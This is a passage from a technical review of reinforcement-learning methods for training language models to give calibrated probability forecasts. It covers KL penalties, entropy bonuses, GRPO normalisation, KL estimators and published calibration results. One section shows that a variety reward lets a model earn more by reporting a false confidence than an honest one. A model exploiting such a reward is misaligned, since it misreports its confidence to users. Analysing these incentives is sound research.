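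Most proposed remedies narrow the bonus or adjust it during training. Jiang and colleagues apply it only to plausible tokens at uncertain points in the reasoning. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) also restricts it to a smaller set of tokens and adjusts its coefficient automatically. Zhang and colleagues raise the coefficient when entropy falls below a set fraction of its starting value and lower it when entropy is above that level. Verma abandoned the bonus and limited updates on the tokens that were causing entropy to collapse. The Magistral team instead let training raise the probability of unlikely tokens faster.

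None of these experiments trained probability forecasts, so their coefficients may not carry over. They also do not imply that lower entropy is always better. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that more severe entropy collapse was associated with worse calibration. That result comes from training on answers that a program can check as right or wrong, whereas under the Brier reward, collapse onto the correct probability is desirable.

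### Rewards for varied confidence across questions

The "entropy reward" that Rodriguez and Rohrbach used to discourage round numbers depends on how confidence values vary across a pool of answers to different questions, so it is not an entropy bonus on the policy. A model that always writes "0.31" for one question and "0.87" for another has no entropy in its choice of either number, but its values vary across the pool.

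In their mathematics runs, the pool contained 384 answers, 32 to each of 12 questions. They divided the scale from 0 to 1 into 100 bins and gave each answer a raw reward of

1 − 100 · (share of the pool in the same bin)

with a minimum of −1. A bin with 1 percent of the answers earns zero, and a bin with 2 percent or more earns −1. They then squared the reward while keeping its sign. A second reward, for uniqueness, falls as more of the pool lies within one percentage point of the answer's confidence.

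Rodriguez and Rohrbach tested how well the confidence values ranked answers. They measured the largest share of answers that a user could accept by setting a minimum confidence, with at most 5 percent of the accepted answers wrong. On mathematics tests similar to the training questions, the share was 42.4 percent with the full method, 30.2 percent without the uniqueness reward, and 20.1 percent without the entropy reward. Variety alone was not enough, since the share was only 16.3 percent without the rewards that directly target this measure. Results on other subjects were mixed. The share was 15.9 percent with the full method, 13.7 percent without the entropy reward, and 18.5 percent without the uniqueness reward.

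These rewards do not preserve the incentive to report truthfully. The Brier term and the entropy reward had equal weights. Moving an answer from a crowded bin to an empty one adds 1.55 to its entropy reward (calculated), while changing the reported confidence lowers its Brier reward by at most 1. On these two terms alone, a false number in an empty bin can therefore earn more than an honest one in a crowded bin. The incentive shrinks as more answers move and the empty bins fill up, but an even spread of confidence is generally miscalibrated too. The model answered 73 percent of the mathematics questions correctly, so calibrated confidences would average 73 percent, whereas evenly spread ones average 50 percent.

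Like an entropy bonus, the entropy reward also partly encourages the model to vary its confidence at random on a single question. If the model gave one consistent confidence value for each of the 12 questions, every value would make up at least 8 percent of the pool and earn the minimum reward.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach do not claim that their confidence values are probabilities, and they recommend converting them with a curve fitted to answers known to be right or wrong. Even after conversion, the expected calibration error on the mathematics tests was 12.5 percent, compared with 8.7 percent for Damani and colleagues' Brier-based method. For models trained and tested on questions about Wikipedia articles, the errors were 8.0 and 1.9 percent. The converted values still had a lower average squared error in mathematics, 0.148 against 0.166, because they separated right answers from wrong ones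 more clearly. Since Rodriguez and Rohrbach's method combines several rewards, these comparisons do not show how much of the calibration error came from the rewards for variety.

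## How strong the penalties are in real training runs

Turtel and colleagues set their KL coefficient, β, to 0.005. With a report spread of 0.10, the formula for the reference weight gives a pull of 20 percent toward the reference model. But the formula applies only if training reaches the maximum of a simple objective, the raw Brier reward minus β times the KL divergence of the whole response. Training software may rescale the score, average over tokens, replace the reference model, estimate the divergence from samples, or stop early. The effective β is the coefficient that would give the same policy under the simple objective. Depending on these choices, it can be a thousand times larger or smaller than the published number.

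### Rescaling the score

Multiplying the score by a positive number c divides the effective β by c, because c · score − β · KL = c · (score − (β/c) · KL). Ye and colleagues use Brier's original score, so c is 2 on a yes-or-no question. They used no KL penalty, but a coefficient of 0.005 in their setup would act like 0.0025 with c = 1.

Adding a bonus to a reward is different from multiplying it. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained OpenForecaster, a model with 8 billion parameters that answers open-ended questions, such as who will become Ukraine's prime minister, and states its confidence. (A later version of the paper has the title *Curating the Future*.) A correct answer given with confidence p earns 2 − (1 − p)², and a wrong one earns −p². If the answer has probability q of being right, the expected reward is

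2q − (p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The extra point for a correct answer affects which answer the model should choose, but the loss from misstating the confidence is still (p − q)², so c is 1.

GRPO does not train on raw rewards. It samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, σ. The KL penalty is usually a separate term that the trainer does not divide. If σ is roughly constant, the average update follows

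(1/σ) · gradient of the score − β · gradient of the KL

The gradient of score/σ − β · KL is 1/σ times the gradient of score − βσ · KL, so the effective β is βσ. With σ = 0.1 and β = 0.005, the effective β is 0.0005, and the reference weight at a report spread of 0.10 is 2 percent instead of 20 percent.

Many forecasting teams have stopped dividing by σ because it can distort probabilities in its own way. Turtel and colleagues ran GRPO with and without the division to isolate its effect, keeping β at 0.005. But dropping the division also strengthened the KL penalty relative to the score, by roughly ten times if σ was near 0.1, so their comparison mixes two changes. Ye and colleagues made a similar comparison without a KL penalty, which avoids this problem.

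In practice σ varies from question to question. A small change in the report p changes the Brier reward by 2|p − y| times as much, so reports with average p̄ and spread s give a σ of about 2|p̄ − y|s. For reports around 50 percent, σ is about equal to s, and the reference weight becomes β/(β + 2s) instead of β/(β + 2s²). At a spread of 0.03 and β = 0.005, the weight is 8 percent with the division by σ and 74 percent without it. The division therefore removes most of the extra pull of a narrow reference model. It also weakens the penalty as training narrows the model's answers. A malformed answer strengthens the penalty by raising σ. If three answers score −0.1 and a fourth scores −1 for bad formatting, σ rises to 0.39.

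Subtracting the group's average has a smaller effect, the same one as in Laya's training. Ye and colleagues prove that the effective β with G answers per group is βG/(G − 1). Turtel and colleagues' groups of four raise the effective β from 0.005 to 0.0067, and the reference weight at a spread of 0.10 from 20 to 25 percent. With OpenForecaster's groups of eight, the weight rises to 22 percent.

These corrections for σ and G apply only when the penalty is a separate term. If the trainer subtracts the penalty from each reward before computing advantages, the score and the penalty are scaled by the same factor, so the published β needs no correction. According to *SeRL* (2025), GRPO uses a separate term, while two related algorithms, REINFORCE++ and RLOO, put the penalty in the reward. The entropy coefficient α converts the same way as β.

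### Sums and averages over tokens

The KL divergence of a response is a sum over its tokens. The score's contribution to the update is also a sum over tokens, of the advantage times the gradient of each token's log-probability. If the software sums both over a response of L tokens, or averages both, the effective β equals the β that was set. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) writes GRPO this way, with both terms inside one average over tokens. If the software sums the score term but averages the penalty, the effective β is β/L. If it averages the score term but sums the penalty, the effective β is βL.

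The objectives printed by Turtel and colleagues do not show whether the KL term is a total over tokens or an average. They average the score term over tokens for GRPO and sum it for ReMax, a related algorithm that gave their best results, but the KL term is outside the sum in both. Suppose responses have 1,000 tokens. If the KL term is an average, the effective β is 0.005 for GRPO without the σ division and 0.000005 for ReMax. If it is a total, the values are 5 and 0.005. At a spread of 0.10, the resulting reference weights range from 0.02 to 99.6 percent. An effective β of 5 would have prevented nearly all learning, so the KL term is probably not a total for GRPO. For ReMax, the reference weight could be either 20 percent or 0.02 percent.

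Even when L cancels, a separate token-by-token penalty omits part of the full penalty. It penalizes each token for its own divergence from the reference model, but not for the divergence that the token leads to later. If an early step in the reasoning makes the model write an unusual number, the penalty for that number applies only to the number, not to the earlier step. So unlike the full penalty, it doesn't push the model toward reasoning after which the reference model would make a good forecast.

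### Resetting the reference model

Turtel and colleagues did not keep their reference model frozen. They replaced it with the current model at the start of each outer iteration of training. Suppose each stage between resets reaches its optimum. The first stage multiplies the original reference probabilities by exp(score/β), and the next multiplies the result by the same factor again. After K stages,

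π(x) ∝ ref(x) · exp[K · score/β]

so the effective β is β/K. With β = 0.005 and a spread of 0.10, the reference weight is 20 percent after one stage, 11 percent after two, 5 percent after five and 2.4 percent after ten. Later stages achieve less because earlier ones have already narrowed the model's answers, and a narrow reference model is harder to leave.

An entropy bonus speeds this up. In a single stage, the bonus leaves the average report unchanged if the reference model's answers form a bell curve. But each stage also raises the previous reference probabilities to the power β/(α + β), and these powers multiply. After K stages, the policy is

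π(x) ∝ ref(x)^h · exp[(1 − h) · score/α], where h = [β/(α + β)]^K

With Turtel and colleagues' coefficients, h is 0.83 after one stage and 0.16 after ten. After ten stages, the reference weight falls to about 1 percent, compared with 2.4 percent without the bonus. After many more stages, the original reference model no longer affects the reports, which scatter around the belief with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points.

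Combining multiple stages with an entropy bonus also reduces the model's preference for round numbers. In the earlier example, the belief was 73 percent and the trained model wrote "0.75" 277 times as often as "0.73". Ten stages would lower that ratio to 135 without an entropy bonus and to 1.8 with one (calculated).

Real stages may be far too short to reach an optimum. Immediately after a reset, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so the KL divergence is at its minimum and has zero slope. If a trainer reset the reference model before every update, the penalty would do nothing, and only the size and number of the updates would limit how far the model moved. Turtel and colleagues do not give the number of resets, so their effective β could lie anywhere between these cases.

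### Stopping early acts like a penalty

A run with no KL penalty can still end close to the reference model if it is short. Consider an idealized policy that stores a separate probability for every response. At each step, training multiplies the probability of response x by exp(η · r(x)) and rescales, where r(x) is the expected score and η is the step size. (An algorithm called natural policy gradient follows this rule for such a policy.) After T steps,

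π(x) ∝ ref(x) · exp[ηT · r(x)]

The best policy under a KL penalty has the same form, with 1/β in place of ηT. Stopping after T steps therefore gives the same result as full training with β = 1/(ηT).

The product ηT measures the amount of training. When ηT reaches 200, the odds of a response relative to one that scores 0.01 worse have grown by a factor of e², or 7.4. The policy is then the same as a KL penalty with β = 0.005 would produce, so the reference weight at a spread of 0.10 is again 20 percent.

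A run may have a penalty and stop early as well. Write ln[π(x)/ref(x)] as g · r(x) plus a constant. Training raises g at a rate of 1, and the penalty lowers it at a rate of βg. Starting from zero, g reaches (1 − e^(−βηT))/β, and the effective β is 1/g:

effective β = β/(1 − e^(−βηT))

When β = 0.005 and ηT = 200, this is 0.0079, which gives the reference a weight of 28 percent. When ηT = 50, the weight is 53 percent with the penalty and 50 percent without it. The coefficient hardly matters in a run that short because the model has not moved far enough from the reference for the penalty to restrain it much.

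Real networks do not follow this rule exactly, because ordinary policy-gradient training changes rare answers more slowly than common ones. If there are two answers and the model adjusts their raw scores directly, the log-odds of the better answer grow at 2f(1 − f) times the ideal rate, where f is that answer's frequency. This factor starts at 0.32 if the reference model gives the better answer 20 percent of the time, and at 0.02 if it gives it 1 percent of the time. Early stopping therefore favors the reference model's common answers more than the formula implies.

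Networks also share parameters across questions, so a model trained on a few hundred lawsuits can learn to lower all its lawsuit forecasts without learning much about any particular case. Early stopping therefore probably leaves less of the reference model's systematic error than the formula predicts, and more of the error that varies by question.

The number of steps is a poor measure of how much a run has changed the model. Most of these teams used Adam or AdamW, optimizers that rescale updates by the recent size of the gradients, so the learning rate matters more than the scale of the reward. Ye and colleagues trained for about 120 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, and Chandak and colleagues for about 1,300 steps at up to 0.000005. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a recipe for its Tinker training service, uses 128 steps at 0.0001, but it trains only small matrices added to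 the model (LoRA). A run can also spend many more steps on some kinds of question than on others. OpenForecaster's training set had about 52,000 open-ended questions and 2,000 yes-or-no ones, in separate batches of 256, so only about 8 of every 210 batches trained yes-or-no forecasts.

Training for longer as a remedy risks overfitting, because the formula uses the expected score but each question has only one outcome. A model that sees the same questions repeatedly can memorize what happened, and its reported probabilities then move past its belief toward 0 or 100 percent. Turtel and colleagues used each question only once because repeated passes led to severe overfitting. Chandak and colleagues made five passes over their data, and the Tinker recipe uses two.

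The penalty may still be biasing forecasts after the score has stopped improving, because a four-point bias worsens the score by only 0.0016. In the Tinker recipe's reference run, the validation reward fell by 0.013 and then rose by 0.022 between successive checkpoints. Fluctuations of that size would hide a remaining bias of a few points.

### Estimating the penalty from samples

Training software estimates the KL divergence from sampled tokens, commonly with one of three estimators. Let δ be ln(π/ref) for a sampled token. The table gives each estimator's average value and its average gradient when the trainer adds it to the loss, assuming the samples come from the current policy.

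| Estimator | Formula | Average value | Average gradient in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | δ | Correct | Zero |
| K2 | δ²/2 | Incorrect | Correct |
| K3 | ref/π − 1 + δ | Correct | That of KL(ref ‖ π) |

An estimator can have the right value and the wrong gradient because changing the model also changes which tokens it samples. Differentiating the formula for tokens already sampled ignores that effect. For K1, what remains is the average gradient of ln π, which is always zero because the probabilities must keep summing to 1. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that K1 gives an unbiased gradient when the trainer puts it in the reward, but a gradient of zero on average in the loss. A configuration could therefore list K1 with a coefficient of 0.005 and apply no penalty on average. (*SeRL* prints its estimators with the ratio of the two models inverted, so its formulas should not be copied.)

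K3 matters most for forecasting because GRPO normally uses it. OpenForecaster used it too, under its common name "low-variance KL". *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives that K3 in the loss has the gradient of the divergence taken in the other direction, KL(ref ‖ π). The best policy then has a different shape. Maximizing the expected score minus β · KL(ref ‖ π), with the probabilities summing to 1, gives

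r(x) + β · ref(x)/π(x) = constant

For a model that writes only a number, under the Brier reward, this becomes

π(p) = β · ref(p)/[κ + (p − q)²]

where κ is a positive constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The bell curve around the belief has turned into a curve with much heavier tails, so the trained model keeps more of the reference model's bad forecasts.

In the iPhone example with a belief of 85 percent, a reference average of 65 percent, a spread of 0.10 and β = 0.005, the average report is 81 percent under the usual KL penalty and 82 percent under K3. But K3 also raises the share of reports below 70 percent from 0.7 percent to about 7 percent, and the loss in expected Brier reward from 0.0036 to 0.0049 (all calculated). K3 can also move the average further from the belief, as in the two-answer model with β = 0.0144, where it lowers the average report from 81 to 80 percent.

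The gradients explain the heavier tails. Zhou and colleagues give the gradient of the K3 penalty on a token as (1 − ref/π) times the gradient of ln π. For a token that training has made a hundred times more common, that factor is 0.99, where K2 would give 4.6. For a token that has become a hundred times rarer, it is −99 instead of −4.6. So K3 does little to stop a new answer from becoming common, but has a strong effect when an old answer is about to disappear. Zhou and colleagues describe the penalty as mainly keeping probabilities from falling too low, and their own method omits it.

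*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a hybrid with the value of K3 and the gradient of K2. It also reports that K2 becomes biased when the samples come from an older version of the model, though generally less than K1 or K3. Such lags are common. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forecasts real events each evening and trains on the outcomes the next day. It issues each new batch of questions half an hour before it collects the previous day's outcomes, so the model has normally been updated once between making a batch of forecasts and training on it. Even without a lag, the software that samples answers and the software that trains the model can compute different token probabilities. Mantic, a forecasting company, reports correcting for this in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*.

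### Published settings

The table lists the settings that forecasting teams have published, along with those of Damani and colleagues.

| Run | KL coefficient | Entropy coefficient | Divides by σ | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, GRPO | 0.005 at the start | 0.001 | Yes | Reset each outer iteration |
| Turtel and colleagues, modified GRPO | 0.005 at the start | 0.001 | No | Reset each outer iteration |
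| Turtel and colleagues, ReMax | 0.005 at the start | 0.001 | No | Reset (schedule undisclosed) |
| Turtel and colleagues, DPO | 0.1 (different units) | 0.001 | Not applicable | Undisclosed |
| Chandak and colleagues, OpenForecaster | 0.005 | Undisclosed | No | Undisclosed |
| Ye and colleagues, OpenForecaster reproduction | 0.005 | 0 | No | Frozen |
| Ye and colleagues, ALPHABET | 0 | 0 | No | None |
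| Damani and colleagues | 0 | Undisclosed | No | None |
| Thinking Machines, Mantic's model | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | No | Undisclosed |
| Thinking Machines, Tinker recipe | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Han and colleagues | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

A training run may have used a nonzero coefficient even if the paper doesn't report one, because the training library applies its default when a team doesn't set a value. Defaults differ between libraries and between versions of the same library. Turtel and colleagues report an initial coefficient of 0.005 and mention a schedule, but don't describe it.

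The β of 0.1 for direct preference optimization (DPO) is not on the same scale as the other values, because DPO learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better, and doesn't use a Brier reward. Suppose the trainer marks whichever forecast came closer to the outcome. The higher forecast is then marked as better whenever the event happens, which has probability q, whether the two forecasts differ by 1 percentage point or by 50. The labels don't record the size of the error, so no conversion factor can turn this β into a penalty on the Brier reward.

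Mantic's model specifies a distribution over when the event might happen instead of writing a probability. Software then calculates the chance that the event happens before the deadline. The formulas still apply if ref(p) is defined as the share of the reference model's responses that lead to probability p. Mantic reports that different responses almost always earned different rewards, so the calculated probabilities probably cluster on round numbers much less than written ones do.

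### The pull these settings imply

The next table gives reference weights calculated for the published runs that were described in enough detail. The calculations assume that the software sums or averages the score and the penalty over tokens in the same way, that the penalty behaves like the true KL divergence, that its coefficient stays constant, and that each stage reaches its optimum. The figure of ten stages is invented.

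| Run | s = 0.03 | s = 0.07 | s = 0.10 | s = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenForecaster reproduction, frozen reference | 76% | 37% | 22% | 11% |
| Turtel and colleagues, modified GRPO, one stage | 79% | 40% | 25% | 13% |
| Turtel and colleagues, modified GRPO, ten stages | 12% | 3% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Turtel and colleagues, GRPO with σ division, one stage | 8% | 3% | 2% | 2% |

The first three rows include the correction for group size. The last row sets σ equal to s and omits the correction, because a standard deviation computed from only four answers tends to be too small, and this roughly cancels the correction.

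Suppose the reference model's average report in the reproduction is 10 points too low. The trained model would still be 3.7 points too low if the spread is 0.07, as estimated earlier from Alur and colleagues' results, and 1.1 points too low if it is 0.15. For open-ended questions, these figures apply to the confidence in a given answer. Because the reproduction used the low-variance estimator, some of the pull would probably appear as stray reports near the reference model's own rather than as a shift in the average.

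A reference weight below 5 percent would turn a 10-point error into less than half a point, which is negligible for most purposes. Solving the weight formula for β shows that this requires

effective β < 2s²/19

or about 0.0005 at a spread of 0.07 and 0.001 at a spread of 0.10. A published coefficient of 0.005 can meet that limit through about ten fully optimized stages, or through division by σ. With a frozen reference model and no division, it misses the limit by a factor of five to ten. ALPHABET and Damani and colleagues' runs have no KL penalty, so only early stopping could leave a pull. In the idealized model, ηT would have to exceed about 1,900 to meet the limit at a spread of 0.07.

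A trainer can estimate the weight w without knowing any of these settings. In the bell-curve model, the variance of the trained model's answers to one question is w times that of the reference model's answers. If sampling both models many times on the same questions shows that the standard deviation has fallen from 0.10 to 0.045, the variance has fallen to about a fifth, so w is about 20 percent. This estimate will be too high if training included an entropy bonus, which widens the spread of answers. It will be too low if the answers collapsed randomly during training, which narrows the spread without moving the average closer to the belief.

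## What trained forecasters show, and other causes of the same errors

No published experiment appears to have trained forecasters at several values of β or α and compared their calibration, so the bias the formulas predict remains untested in forecasting. Two experiments on other tasks come close to this test. Several forecasting runs at a single setting show how much error remains after training, but not what caused it.

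*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* compares entropy coefficients of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002 in training on checkable problems. A negative coefficient penalizes randomness. Overconfidence fell with each increase in the coefficient. This agrees with the formula for rewarding single answers, in which a larger bonus keeps the policy from concentrating on one answer. But the researchers measured the probabilities of whole responses, and the reward did not score those probabilities, so the result may not carry over to a written "0.85".

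*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) tests the mathematics more directly, in a simulated model that either answers a question or abstains. Let D be the average reward that the model loses by answering. With a KL penalty, the log-odds of answering should in theory settle at the reference model's log-odds minus D/β, and with an entropy bonus, at −D/α. These are the same formulas that gave the frequency of "yes" earlier, and the simulation matched both to three decimals. The time needed to reach the KL optimum grew exponentially with 1/β, so a real run with a small β could end long before reaching it.

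### How much error remains after training

Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 that a language model had generated from news. They tested it on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. Before this training, the model had an average squared error of 0.215 and an expected calibration error of 0.089. The best trained model, with seven forecasts combined per question, reached 0.190 and 0.062. Market prices did better on both measures, at 0.151 and 0.043.

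The remaining error of 0.062 is not enough to establish that the trained model inherited miscalibration, as would be expected under a KL penalty. Expected calibration error ignores the direction of the gaps between forecasts and observed frequencies, so hedging and overconfidence can produce the same value. With 1,265 questions in ten equal bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster of similar accuracy would show an error of about 0.03 by chance (calculated). If the trained model had kept a quarter of the untrained model's error, the inherited part would be about 0.022, too small to distinguish from that noise.

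A comparison with runs that had no KL penalty is more informative. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 news questions and tested them on 965 others. The versions differed only in the proper score used as the reward. To keep the proper scores' incentives intact, the researchers used neither a KL penalty nor the division by σ.

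| Run | KL penalty | Squared error, before and after | Calibration error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, ReMax, seven forecasts combined | Yes | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 |
| Turtel and colleagues, modified GRPO | Yes | 0.215 → 0.192 | 0.089 → 0.054 |
| Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, Brier reward | No | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.057 |
| Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, logarithmic reward | No | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.043 |

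The two Brier-trained models with a KL penalty kept 61 and 70 percent of their original calibration error, and the one without a penalty kept 52 percent. When the team repeated the Brier run with three random seeds, the error averaged 0.066, or 60 percent of the original. These results show that an error of this size can remain without a penalty, but they do not measure the penalty's effect, because the two papers used different models, questions and bins.

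The runs without a penalty also hint at the pull toward the untrained model's forecasts that early stopping should cause. One of the five rewards, Beta(8,8), has curvature concentrated around 50 percent. Its curvature at 10 percent is about 1,300 times smaller (calculated), so it does little to correct a forecast of 10 percent that should be 5. In theory, a short run with this reward should leave much of the untrained model's error on unlikely events. Only 28.5 percent of the test events happened, so many of the questions were about unlikely events. The calibration error fell only from 0.110 to 0.095, the smallest improvement of the five. However, this was a single run, and the model also wrote by far the longest responses, so the curvature may not be the whole explanation.

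The comparison between the Brier and logarithmic rewards supports the same conclusion. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the improvement under each reward into less bias, less random noise and more information. Across three seeds, the logarithmic reward removed more bias and noise, while the Brier reward added more information. One would expect the logarithmic reward, which has higher curvature, to leave less bias and noise after the same number of steps.

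Other teams published accuracy without a usable measure of calibration. Ye and colleagues trained ALPHABET with neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus. Brier's original score, where lower is better, fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on the Forecast-Dojo benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on FutureX. When the untrained and trained models forecast from the same saved articles, the trained model's score was lower by about 0.06. When the same model forecast from articles ALPHABET had found instead of those the untrained model had found, its score fell by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from using the evidence better.

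Ye and colleagues also reproduced OpenForecaster with a KL penalty on the same starting model. Its score got worse on Forecast-Dojo, from 0.731 to 0.765, but improved on FutureX, from 0.612 to 0.583. The worse score shouldn't be attributed to the penalty, because the reproduction was trained on open-ended questions with fixed articles and had no practice searching. It also gave a confidence for only one answer, and the evaluation divided the remaining probability equally among the others.

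Thinking Machines reports that Mantic's version of gpt-oss-120b improved from 38.6 to 45.8 on a rescaled logarithmic score, where answering 50 percent to everything earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Reporting 81 percent for a belief of 85 percent lowers the expected score by about 0.8 points (calculated), so a gain of 7.2 points is compatible with a bias of that size or with none.

The most striking result that resembles hedging comes from Levy, who trained models on resolved questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus and gave them access to old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models consistently settled on 50 percent for every question, which gives an average squared error of 0.25 whatever happens.

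Neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus readily explains this. A KL penalty would produce it only if the reference model's forecasts already averaged about 50 percent on every question, and an entropy bonus would scatter written forecasts instead of fixing them on one number. Lack of evidence would explain it only if about half the events happened. If 35 percent had happened, for example, a model that knew nothing else could have answered 35 percent and scored 0.2275. Levy does not state a KL coefficient and attributes the failure to noisy outcomes.

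Training on outcomes later succeeded with a much larger model, DeepSeek V3.1, and many more search tools. *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, by ivy0, reports steady improvement on 100 Metaculus questions. ivy0 mentions an Oxford thesis on the same subject and is apparently Levy. Because the model, the tools and the questions all changed, the success does not show what had gone wrong before.

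### Fewer extreme forecasts after removing the σ division

The clearest change in the shape of forecasts is between two of Turtel and colleagues' runs. With standard GRPO, 39.3 percent of forecasts were below 10 percent or above 90 percent, and many were exactly 0 or 100 percent. Without the division by σ, the share was 7.9 percent. They attribute the change to the division, which they say encourages overconfidence.

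*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) demonstrated this effect with simulated events of known probability. Models trained with the division moved to the lowest available forecast for events less likely than 50 percent and to the highest for the rest. Their calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. When a language model predicted the results of gene-editing experiments, the error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

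A short calculation shows why. Suppose the model's reports for a question cluster narrowly around p̄. If the event happens, the Brier rewards in the group have a standard deviation proportional to 1 − p̄, and if it doesn't, proportional to p̄. Dividing by σ therefore gives the two outcomes different weights. Ye and colleagues derive the probability that training then aims for, which in this case satisfies

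odds of the target = odds of q × odds of p̄

The logarithmic score leads to the same equation. With a belief of 70 percent and reports around 70, the target is 84 percent. Once the reports reach 84, the target is 93, and it keeps rising until the reports reach the top of the scale. The target matches the reports only when the belief is exactly 50 percent.

Removing the division also raises the effective β, so the stronger KL penalty may have caused part of the drop from 39.3 to 7.9 percent. Suppose the belief is 4 percent and the reference model's reports average 30 percent. With a reference weight of 2 percent, the trained model reports 4.5 percent, which counts as extreme. Raising the weight to 25 percent moves the report to 10.5 percent, which doesn't count as extreme. But if the reference model was reset often, the weight could have been near 1 percent even without the division, and the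 penalty would explain almost none of the drop.

Ye and colleagues compared training with and without the division, using no KL penalty. The final score was 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it (lower is better), and the forecasts with the division were too extreme. This result and the simulated events make the division the more likely main cause of the extreme forecasts in Turtel and colleagues' GRPO run. The KL penalty may still have helped keep extreme forecasts rare after the division was removed.

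A share of 7.9 percent is not by itself evidence of hedging. A calibrated forecaster with an average squared error of 0.19 would typically report about 25 or 75 percent, because the expected squared error of a calibrated forecast q is q(1 − q), which is about 0.19 at those values. Whether the model should have given more extreme forecasts depends on the information it had.

### Noise from single outcomes

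Each question supplies only one outcome, so a wrong forecast can score higher than an honest one by chance. Suppose an event has a probability of 50 percent. A report of 50 earns 0.0025 more on average than a report of 55. On a single question, the report of 55 earns 0.0475 more if the event happens and 0.0525 less if it doesn't. The standard deviation of this difference is twenty times its average, so the average difference equals one standard error only after about 400 such questions (all calculated).

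Levy tested the effect of this noise with arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. In one version, the model's reward was higher the closer its answer was to the true one. In the other, the trainer treated the true answer as a percentage, tossed a coin with that probability of heads, and rewarded the model for being close to 100 if the coin landed heads or 0 if it landed tails. The reward is proper, so the best answer is the same in both versions.

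After 512 examples, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave the right answer 75 percent of the time in the first version and about 65 percent in the second. A third model, rewarded only for correct formatting, reached about 67.5 percent. Training on coin flips did no better than training with no information about the answers.

Levy concluded that the noise was harmful, but these runs also used σ division, according to a note added in October 2026. In the first version, the division does not change which answer is best, because the reward contains no random outcome. In the coin-flip version, it pushes answers away from the true percentage toward 0 or 100. The experiment therefore compares a clean reward with one that is both noisy and distorted.

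A KL penalty moves reports toward the reference model's average in every training run, whereas errors from noisy outcomes change with the random seed, so averaging several trained models partly cancels them. In Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues' repeated runs, the calibration error ranged from 0.031 to 0.063 under the logarithmic reward alone. A researcher who compares two values of β with one run each could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the penalty.

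Training on market prices avoids most of the noise, since a price is already a probability, but the model also learns any errors in the price. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes this as accepting more bias in exchange for less variance. According to ivy0, training on prices improved forecasts quickly on heavily traded questions but generalized poorly to others, possibly because the model learned to look for published forecasts instead of reasoning.

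### Unparseable answers and damaged reasoning

Models sometimes give no usable probability, so researchers have to assign a score. In testing, Turtel and colleagues gave such answers a squared error of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50 percent would receive. Researchers who also count these answers as 50 percent when averaging a model's forecasts can make the model appear to hedge. For example, if a model believes an event is 85 percent likely and reports that number in nine-tenths of its answers, but gives no number in the rest, its average forecast becomes 81.5 percent.

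A badly chosen default reward for missing answers can also change which questions the model answers. If the default were −0.1 in training, the model would get a higher average reward by giving no number whenever it believed the probability was between about 11 and 89 percent, leaving only extreme forecasts. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by assigning missing answers −1 in training, the lowest possible Brier reward.

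Unparseable answers account for part of the difference that Ye and colleagues found. With the Brier reward, 121 of 3,188 forecasts were invalid with the σ division and 3 without it, and each received the worst possible score of 2. Excluding them shrinks the difference in average score from 0.090 to about 0.04 (calculated). With the logarithmic reward, only 10 forecasts were invalid with the division and 13 without it, yet the difference was still 0.092, so invalid answers cannot be the main reason the division does harm. Counting invalid answers separately is enough to detect this problem.

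Damage to the reasoning is harder to recognize. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate a team's chance of winning during American football games. Training failed when they rewarded the model using the actual result of each game. They attribute the failure to the noise in a single result and to updates that corrupted the written reasoning. Each update changes the whole response, so a lucky forecast also reinforces whatever reasoning came before it.

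When the reward used the frequency of wins in similar past situations instead of the result, a model that gave its forecast directly became as well calibrated as the betting market. When the model reasoned first, blocking updates to the reasoning meant that the forecast still followed from it. The new reward still has some noise, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* points out, because it estimates each frequency from a limited number of roughly similar situations.

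One can check for damaged reasoning by asking the trained model for a forecast without reasoning, or by giving its reasoning to another model and comparing the two models' forecasts. If the error disappears when the model forecasts without reasoning, the reasoning is a more likely cause than a pull on the final number. A KL penalty also applies to the reasoning, so raising its coefficient β may protect the reasoning while strengthening the pull on the number. Calibration error could therefore fall at first and then rise as β increases.

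### Honest uncertainty

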